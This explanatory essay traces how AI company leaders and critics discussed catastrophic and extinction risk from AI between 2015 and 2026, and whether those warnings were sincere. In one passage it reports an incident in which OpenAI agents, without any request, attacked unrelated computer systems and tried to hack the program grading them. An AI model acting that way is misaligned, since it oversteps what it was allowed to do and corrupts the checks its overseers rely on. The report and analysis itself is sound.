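On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signers wanted the world to treat reducing the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", together with other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a pause, licence or law.

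Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed this time. In its later comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute also lists as signatories Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, the OpenAI board member Adam D'Angelo and two co-founders of xAI. Gates signed too. Musk, who had warned about extinction for longer than any of them, did not. Nadella, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang and Bezos did not sign either, although Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, did.

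The laboratory heads had an obvious reason to prefer the May statement, which required nothing in particular of them, whereas the March letter would have required them to stop work. The statement also gave no probability of extinction, so someone who put it at 1 per cent could sign alongside someone who put it at 50 per cent. The center said people still found it hard to talk about extreme risks, and hoped a short text would make it easier. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, rejected the idea that signers were neglecting bias, misinformation or cyberattacks, arguing that societies can manage several risks at once.

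The warnings came in 2023 because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject urgent to senators and journalists, who now asked the laboratory heads about it. The models were also improving fast, which probably made an old worry feel closer. Critics suspected that the companies stood to gain from the publicity or from regulation. Whatever the motive, the concern predated these products. Altman had called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, and Amodei had worked on AI safety research since 2016.

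### The large companies play it down

The divide between specialist laboratories and large firms also existed within Google. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders did not. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and respond without the same delay. Pichai did mention loss of control once, when CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him about the downsides of AI in April 2023. He said that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing", and the voice-over then explained that he meant control over disinformation and fake images. By the Paris summit in February 2025, he thought the biggest risk could be "missing out".

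Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, also gave two rather different answers. In February 2023 he agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and suggested using powerful models first where humans were "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge. In June he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about AI becoming as capable as people, even if it happened fast. He welcomed quick progress because the industrial revolution had been very late to reach the places where he grew up, and he was looking for something that would bring abundance to everyone.

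Jensen Huang was more dismissive, although he had signed the mild open letter of 2015. When the journalist Stephen Witt pressed him about robots for a *New Yorker* profile in November 2023, he said that he knew how the technology worked, "so there's nothing there", and compared it to a microwave oven. But someone can know how a chip processes data without knowing what a trained model will do with it. At a public event, Huang also acted out an AI that escapes its computer and starts pressing buttons, and said that no AI should learn without a human in the loop, which is a safeguard against the danger he dismissed to Witt.

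Bezos said in December 2023 that AI was much more likely to "help us and save us" than to destroy us. He had held the same view in 2018 but expressed it less warmly. Zuckerberg moved a little from his 2016 description of fears about AI as "more hysterical." In April 2024 he said that nothing his company or others would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. He worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having very powerful AI, and thought the concern about biological weapons made sense, but he called deception by AI systems a longer-term, theoretical risk.

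Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, sounded closer to the laboratory heads. In May 2023 he called AI an "existential risk", meaning "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". On the definitions used here, that is catastrophic risk, and Lovely notes that he stressed misuse by bad actors rather than loss of control. Schmidt thought anything able to kill a million people should be regulated. In May he also put the United States two or three years ahead of China, but that November, at Harvard, he said it was falling behind. He argued that even a lead of a few months could matter greatly. Someone who fears misuse can therefore favour speed, since the way to counter a hostile power with strong AI may be to build it first.

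### Andreessen's reply

The most thorough case against the warnings came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October. In its strongest form, his argument has four parts.

- Animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to. AI is code that people build, own and control, so the idea that it will decide to kill us is a "category error".
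- The people who predict extinction don't say what evidence would prove them wrong, or how anyone would recognise the danger zone. A fear that nothing can disprove could justify almost any restriction.
- Delay has victims. AI could speed up medicine and science and teach every child, and people will die for want of the treatments it would have found. The manifesto calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder".
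- The real dangers have ordinary remedies. Crimes committed with AI are already crimes, defenders can use AI too, and past automation created more work than it destroyed. A licensing regime would protect a few large companies from competition and might let China win.

Andreessen therefore wanted companies of every size, and the makers of free open-source models, to build AI as fast as they could.

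His first point, like Bezos's 2018 remark about instincts, does not address Altman's 2015 argument, which required only that an AI have a badly chosen goal, not a will to live. The second point is much harder to answer, because the 2023 warnings rested mainly on reasoning about systems that did not exist, and the one-sentence statement did not specify any signs to watch for. The third is correct that caution has drawbacks, but deciding whether they are justified still requires estimating the risk.

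### Altman grows calmer

Altman became more optimistic in tone before the end of 2023. In an interview that Lovely thinks may have been his last before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him that November, he said, "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct," and that he expected "the best world ever". Days before the dismissal, he told an audience in San Francisco that current models were fine and would not need heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations". His view on regulation is consistent with what he had told Humanloop in May. His doubt that humanity will go extinct is harder to reconcile with his "lights out" remark in January, unless he had always considered extinction an unlikely worst case.

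In September 2024 he published an essay called *The Intelligence Age*, in which the only risk he named was change in employment. That December he told a *New York Times* conference that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches the human mind) would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". He said many safety concerns would arise in the long period between AGI and superintelligence. He now placed the danger further in the future, though he had not withdrawn the warning. In 2015 he had called it sloppy thinking to feel safe because a dangerous machine seemed distant.

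The clearest reversal was on regulation. In 2023 Altman proposed an agency to license AI, but when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". He still put making AI reliably follow human wishes ahead of making it widely available. The Future of Life Institute judged that he appeared to have tempered his warnings, which is fair given these statements.

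By November 2025 OpenAI's official warnings had become stronger again. In an update that the institute quotes, the company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems that improve themselves.

### Amodei's number and his jobs warning

In July 2023 Amodei warned the Senate that AI could help people make biological weapons within two or three years. He was asked on a podcast that October for his probability of doom, and said the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be 10 to 25 per cent.

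His range combined the chances of a failure of the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI provokes, and a society that cannot cope. Many of those outcomes would leave survivors, so the range is an estimate of catastrophic risk. People often repeat it as his estimate of the chance of extinction, but nobody can work out from it how likely he thought extinction was.

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, written partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". When an interviewer asked for his current probability the next month, he replied that he had never liked the term. He said people should measure risks as they appeared and disrupt economic progress as little as possible, because "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Lovely found this change of emphasis significant because he considered Amodei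 the most worried of the executives in his collection apart from Musk.

In February 2025 Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and said misuse and AI autonomy could threaten millions of lives. In May he warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and said on television that he was "raising the alarm". In September, at an Axios event in Washington, he again gave a number, putting the chance that things would go very badly at 25 per cent. His refusal in November 2024 therefore looks more like a dislike of the question, or a passing choice of tone, than a change in his estimate.

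The jobs warning broadened his message to include workers who would lose their income within a few years. He still warned of threats to millions of lives, and in January 2026 he repeated both warnings. LongPort reports that he expected annual economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent alongside the loss of half the entry-level office jobs in one to five years. In a long essay the same month, he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He was equally critical of the later fashion for talking only about opportunity, and wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

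Other executives had not softened their warnings. Musk told senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", and a year later put the chance of it going bad at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2025 Hassabis compared AI to nuclear energy and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". The calmer tone of 2024 and 2025 therefore came mainly from Altman and, for a shorter time, Amodei. It drew attention because they ran the two best-known specialist AI companies.

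### Jobs talk softens in 2026

By June 2026 several executives had begun to retreat from a different warning, that AI would replace human workers. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* collects their earlier and later remarks. Altman told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In May 2026 he told Reuters that he was "delighted to be wrong", since he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted early in 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Months later he stressed that he had said "tasks", not jobs.

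Huang drew the same distinction between a task and a job. He argued that a radiologist's task is to read scans but the job is to care for patients, and that predictions that AI would replace radiologists had only put people off a profession that was now short of staff. In 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted to be honest with the groups of workers who might lose their jobs. In 2026, he complained that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible". Bezos suggested that workers should be happy about AI.

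Gizmodo attributes the new tone to public relations, citing AI's unpopularity and local campaigns against data centres. That may explain Lehane's change of tone, since he came close to saying so himself. Altman, though, had compared his forecast with events and found it too gloomy, as a forecaster should. Suleyman was partly clarifying his earlier claim and partly retreating from it, because few people who heard that a lawyer's tasks would be fully automated would have thought the lawyer's job was safe.

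Within three months, some of the same people were warning about loss of control more loudly than they had in 2023, so none of this was a retreat on that risk. Pessimism about AI is therefore not a single quantity that rises and falls.

### September 2026: "We must slow the pace"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

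The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

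Andreessen asked in 2023 what would count as evidence. This incident is a fairly good answer, because the agents did harm that nobody intended, without being alive or hating anyone. It does not show that such a system could cause extinction, and Amodei, whose example was a catastrophe measured in money, did not say it did.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit independent evaluators, as banks sometimes admit supervisors, and give them the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said none of this meant halting model training.

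Other executives responded within hours. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. Days earlier, it had called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). That call is hard to reconcile with Altman's resistance in 2025 to government approval, though a safety requirement need not involve permission before each release.

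Zuckerberg and Huang disagreed. Zuckerberg trusted the market to make models safe, and Huang thought existing laws were enough to hold companies responsible (Caparroz's *Mark Zuckerberg e Jensen Huang se juntam contra a pausa no desenvolvimento*, 2026). At a San Francisco conference on 15 September, where Amodei repeated his call, Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). He also told President Trump, who had dismissed the warnings of doom as a hoax, "you saw through all of that" (PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*). Much as in 2023, people who ran specialist laboratories wanted limits and the heads of Meta and Nvidia did not.

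There is good evidence that Amodei's stated view on slowing down changed. In November 2024 he strongly opposed it, and in September 2026 he called for it, naming the events that had persuaded him. His general fear of catastrophe had been steady for years, so the change was in what he thought companies should do about it.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each published a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and he thought people could build it safely. He outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He wanted a federal law to set minimum standards that states could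 exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness.

He also announced that Anthropic had put off the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to guard the model better against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help improve future models. In a passage reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months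 apart.

Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Musk had told the governors in 2017 that shareholders would punish any company that held back while its rivals went ahead, and Anthropic's listing would now test that prediction. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises the more basic objection that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. If that assumption is wrong, a company that races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example is making the race worse.

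In a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore wanted laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improved.

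*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as a proposal to other laboratories. In 2015, Altman wanted governments to set such checkpoints. A voluntary agreement is easier to start, but any company that thinks it is falling behind can leave it.

The laboratories would also need a way to measure a model's capabilities. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and a lower figure means better prediction. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, but it doesn't directly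 measure whether a model can break into a computer network or resist being switched off.

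## Were the warnings sincere, or did they serve the companies?

When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023, many people suspected a commercial motive. Critics on the left popularised the suspicion, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later repeated versions of it. The suspicion usually combines three charges: that warnings advertise the product's power, that they invite rules which favour incumbents, and that they draw attention away from present harms. Any one of these could be true of an executive without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

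| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Companies warn loudest when raising money or launching models, and investors pay more as a result | Companies play the danger down to investors, or the firms that gain most from excitement about AI do not warn |
| Warnings invite rules that favour incumbents | Companies that warn also lobby for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet | They oppose binding rules altogether, or back rules that fall mainly on themselves |
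| Warnings draw attention from present harms | Concern about bias, fraud or job loss falls after the warnings, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would have | Warnings leave that concern unchanged or increase it |

Motive and effect are separate questions. A sincere warning can distract lawmakers, and a cynical one can fail to.

### Danger as an advertisement

A machine that could end the world would have to be very capable, so warning about it might make investors keener to own part of it. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of doomsday encourages investment and fuels a race between countries. The philosopher David Thorstad made a slightly different objection, that companies use such talk to make themselves look safety-minded, rather than to make their products look powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises both complaints.

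Garrison Lovely tested the accusation in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in late 2024. If fear of extinction served the interests of large technology companies, he reasoned, their leaders should have been spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Nvidia's market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Yet Nvidia's Huang dismissed the danger. Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote to shareholders about AI's benefits and did not mention extinction. Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation without answering the question. Lovely found only one current head of the largest firms, Musk, who said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk.

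This is good evidence against a conspiracy of big technology companies, but it is less informative about OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia and Amazon can profit from AI that customers regard as ordinary and reliable, but a laboratory that wants billions of dollars for a system it has not yet built must persuade investors that the system will be extraordinary. One of Lovely's readers made a related point by quoting a paper on open-source AI. Two organisations close to Microsoft had lobbied in seemingly opposite directions, each taking a position that suited its own business. GitHub, which depends on open-source software, wanted it left unregulated, while OpenAI argued against openly releasing models above a certain level of capability.

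Lovely's stronger evidence is about timing. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, when he had no such product to advertise. When Zuckerberg tried to talk Musk out of his fears in 2014, Zuckerberg was worried that lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook were endangering the world, so at least one executive expected the warnings to be bad for business. An employee of a leading AI company who had spoken privately with "basically everyone relevant" also told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine. One anonymous colleague's account is weak evidence, though Lovely says it matches his own reporting.

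He adds that Altman and Amodei softened their message as their companies grew, which would be strange if the warnings brought in the money. He attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that the two men may have revised their views. A critic could reply that a start-up may need dramatic warnings to attract its first investors and engineers, and reassurance once it has millions of customers. The pattern also did not last. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published its plans to sell shares, and by then the company was profitable.

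Anthropic's share prospectus is a better test of sincerity than most speeches, because the company wrote it for potential investors. It warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the worst accidents. The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

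The length of a risk disclosure alone proves little, since companies have legal reasons to disclose too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as routine. He thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. If warnings of danger helped sell shares, one would expect Anthropic to have emphasized them more.

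Thorstad's version of the charge fits the prospectus better. Anthropic's founders told investors that they had created the company largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The warnings did not scare investors away, but nobody knows how much a reputation for safety added to the price.

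### Rules that suit the largest firms

A company with thousands of staff can afford a compulsory test or licence more easily than a start-up can. Andreessen objected to licensing on this ground in 2023, and some of the laboratories' proposals do suit them. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed a legal duty to disclose a safety framework. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks, as Anthropic noted, so such a law would cost the leading companies little.

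Anthropic said it supported a law because companies could otherwise withdraw their voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful. That is a fair reason, and Anthropic has itself since shown how easily a company can change a voluntary promise. But a company could also propose the same rule to burden its rivals. To judge the motive, it would help to know how the rule treats small firms and whether the company still supports it when lawmakers make it stricter.

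The fate of California's Senate Bill 1047 weakens the charge of regulatory capture. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped draft the bill, which would have required safety tests for AI models and made large companies legally liable. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that Altman signed the extinction statement to invite regulation. Lovely concludes that most of the industry does not want to be regulated, whatever it has said. This supports a different complaint, that executives asked for regulation in general but resisted specific rules.

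A company can also oppose a strict bill and draft one that suits it. In October 2026, critics attacked a leaked draft of a federal bill written by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### The tobacco comparison

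Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives are pursuing the same end as cigarette companies once did, but by a new method. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific case against smoking, and decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly. According to Kayser-Bril, AI executives talk about harm that has not happened yet instead of calling the evidence of present harm too weak. He argues that this makes present problems look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control the technology.

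Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Musk asked for a pause that none of them observed. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Months afterwards, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He also says Musk had done something similar in 2013, when he promoted an imaginary transport system to block plans for a high-speed railway in California.

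ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and von der Leyen's 2023 speech, and its release alone could have changed her mind about AI. The pause letter also doesn't fit well with the idea that the warnings were a company strategy, because the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it.

The comparison with other industries is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. Kayser-Bril points out that even nuclear companies, which know a good deal about catastrophe, always minimised the risk. He takes this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' trick is, but executives who believed in the danger would also break with custom. He also reports that in March 2026, in a lawsuit over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak, the same defence tobacco companies once used. Meta had plenty of present harm to hide, but it did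 not need warnings of extinction to hide it, and its chief executive is among those who dismissed such warnings.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw that the story worked and pushed it than that they planned it in a secret meeting. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) likewise call the public warnings "strategic opportunism". They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold, poorly supported claims and little about who owns the infrastructure or holds the power. This is a serious criticism of the academic literature, but a review of journal articles cannot establish why Altman or Musk gave their warnings. Bareis and colleagues also credit Andreessen and Vance with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, even though Andreessen had argued against the warnings and Vance had repeated the charge that they were self-serving.

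### A close reading of OpenAI

Molina Avila (2025), in *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, looked at what one company actually said. The material came from three places:

- Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023, without that of the other two witnesses
- two video interviews from 2023, one with Altman and one with Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer
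- the safety pages of OpenAI's website, including a short video, as they stood in June 2024

Molina Avila used a method that relates a text's wording to its history and to the speaker's power. The analyst examines how the text names people and things, what qualities it gives them, and what it emphasizes or downplays.

The dissertation describes three habits in how OpenAI talked about AI. OpenAI paired enormous benefits with catastrophic dangers, as when it wrote on a web page that superintelligence might solve the world's most important problems or lead to human extinction. It spread responsibility, as when Altman told senators that users of AI tools also bear a lot of it. And it described AI as the next step in one long technological revolution, which makes refusing it seem pointless. Molina Avila concludes that OpenAI emphasised future threats while playing down bias, disinformation and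 economic disruption, and that this could lead to laws with the same priorities.

The finding about responsibility is the most convincing, because the quotations support it directly. The claim about emphasis needs a count, which the dissertation does not give. Its coding table has 54 references under future scenarios and 93 under trust and power, but no separate category for present harms for comparison. One of its main examples of a shift towards extreme future risks is Altman's remark that the technology could go "quite wrong", but he also talked about jobs at that hearing.

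Molina Avila acknowledges that another analyst might reach different conclusions from the same texts, and that this kind of research takes the side of dominated groups. The dissertation examines OpenAI's statements, not reactions to them, so its remarks about law and public opinion are predictions.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the distraction argument from critics' statements in the press. The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper examines whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

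- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, both for the money and for the fear.
- **Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves.** They are prominent, but they were powerful already, and executives in other industries have usually played risks down.
- **Companies steer discussion towards the future.** The paper finds little evidence of this. In 2024, for example, Google's Pichai publicly called the biased output of its image generator unacceptable and withdrew the feature.
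- **Politicians legislate for future AI.** California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

The paper disputes the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because a law against present harm may also reduce future danger. It concedes that there could be some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

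The point about ChatGPT is strong, and it applies equally to Kayser-Bril's timeline. The point about politicians is weaker. A governor signing bills on deepfakes shows that present harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction. The reconstruction also requires critics to prove all four effects, though one would be enough to distract people. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

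A more modest version of the argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but says that researchers and policymakers with limited resources should spend most of them on more urgent risks. This is sensible if the danger is remote, and the article argued that it was, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Fifteen months later Anthropic told investors that its models wrote a large and growing share of its code and increasingly performed its research. Putting urgent risks first is still sensible, but it no longer clearly favours postponing work on loss of control. Commercial interests can also favour playing the danger down. Brookings discloses that Meta is an unrestricted donor and says that donations do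 not influence its authors.

### Warning about AI and building it

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

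The center made three more specific complaints, which are set out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). It said that Anthropic had warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, had in February 2026 dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first complaint fits the prospectus. Mowshowitz describes self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

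The signers agree about little else. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Both can object that Anthropic's words do not match its actions, but presumably Soares would want the company to change its actions, while Verdon would want it to change what it says. Some signers also have business interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should also discount these signers' criticism somewhat.

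In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023 before either of that year's open letters, Anthropic explained that it was building AI because safety researchers need the most capable models. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that only large models could provide convincing evidence of their own dangers. It admitted that this research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying obsolete systems. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research, releasing it only when the gap with other companies' public models had narrowed.

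Amodei added a competitive argument in an October 2026 reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. He argues that a company that builds AI responsibly raises standards for the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top", and he thinks this works far better when that company is at the frontier of AI development.

If these arguments are right, someone can fear catastrophe and still build AI without contradiction, so continued building is poor evidence that the fear is fake. But a company that cared only about profit would act the same way, so Anthropic's following these arguments is not good evidence of sincerity either. What the company gives up is more useful evidence.

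Amodei gave Calvin a list of such sacrifices, which Mowshowitz reproduces. It includes strict filters against biological weapons, support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them. Calvin's own list included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research and the weaker safety policy. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled some other matters better.

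Losing the government as a customer is better evidence of principle than any essay, but it does not show that Anthropic would stop building something it considered too dangerous. In 2023 the company said it planned to promise not to develop models beyond a certain capability level unless it could meet safety standards. It made such promises, but in February 2026 it abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but a month later it postponed training its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The delay was a concession, though Anthropic decides how long it lasts. Under the abandoned commitment, its length would have depended on whether the company could show that the risks were under control.

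## What did other professions say in op-eds and open letters?

Doctors, IT specialists, diplomats, lawyers and actors rarely had an AI company to promote, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as advertising, but they did have jobs, fees and professional standing to protect. Most wrote first about harm close to their own work. Warnings of catastrophe came mainly from academics, from doctors who also campaign against nuclear weapons and, by 2025, from former national security officials.

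### A count of Swedish op-eds

The closest thing to a systematic count comes from Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, read them all, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. One rejected article, about linking military and civilian research, named AI only as an example.

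Three native Swedish speakers with doctorates, in economics, computer science and political science, divided the 74 pieces among themselves. They summarised each piece in one sentence and then classified its attitude to risk. Short-term risk meant a concrete problem here and now, such as racial bias in the facial recognition that police use. Long-term risk meant a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. A risk counted only if it was part of the core argument. The coders found a long-term risk in 11 pieces, a short-term risk in 31 and neither in 32.

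| Authors | Long-term | Short-term | No risk | Sum of these cells | Total the paper prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Campaign groups and other non-profits | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 | 74 | 74 |

For four of the five groups, the cells do not add up to the paper's printed total. Each discrepancy is only one or two pieces, so the broad pattern holds, but a percentage for any of the smaller groups would be unreliable.

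Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces. One came from industry and two from mixed teams, while politicians and campaign groups wrote none. Long-term pieces made up 26 per cent of those written only by academics, compared with 7 per cent (three of 43) of the rest. Politicians mostly wrote about AI without making any risk central.

Computer scientists, the academics who knew most about the technology, wrote none of the 11 Swedish pieces raising the alarm about long-term risk. Most came from mathematicians, economists and philosophers. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them, so Sweden's long-term debate would have looked a good deal smaller without that person.

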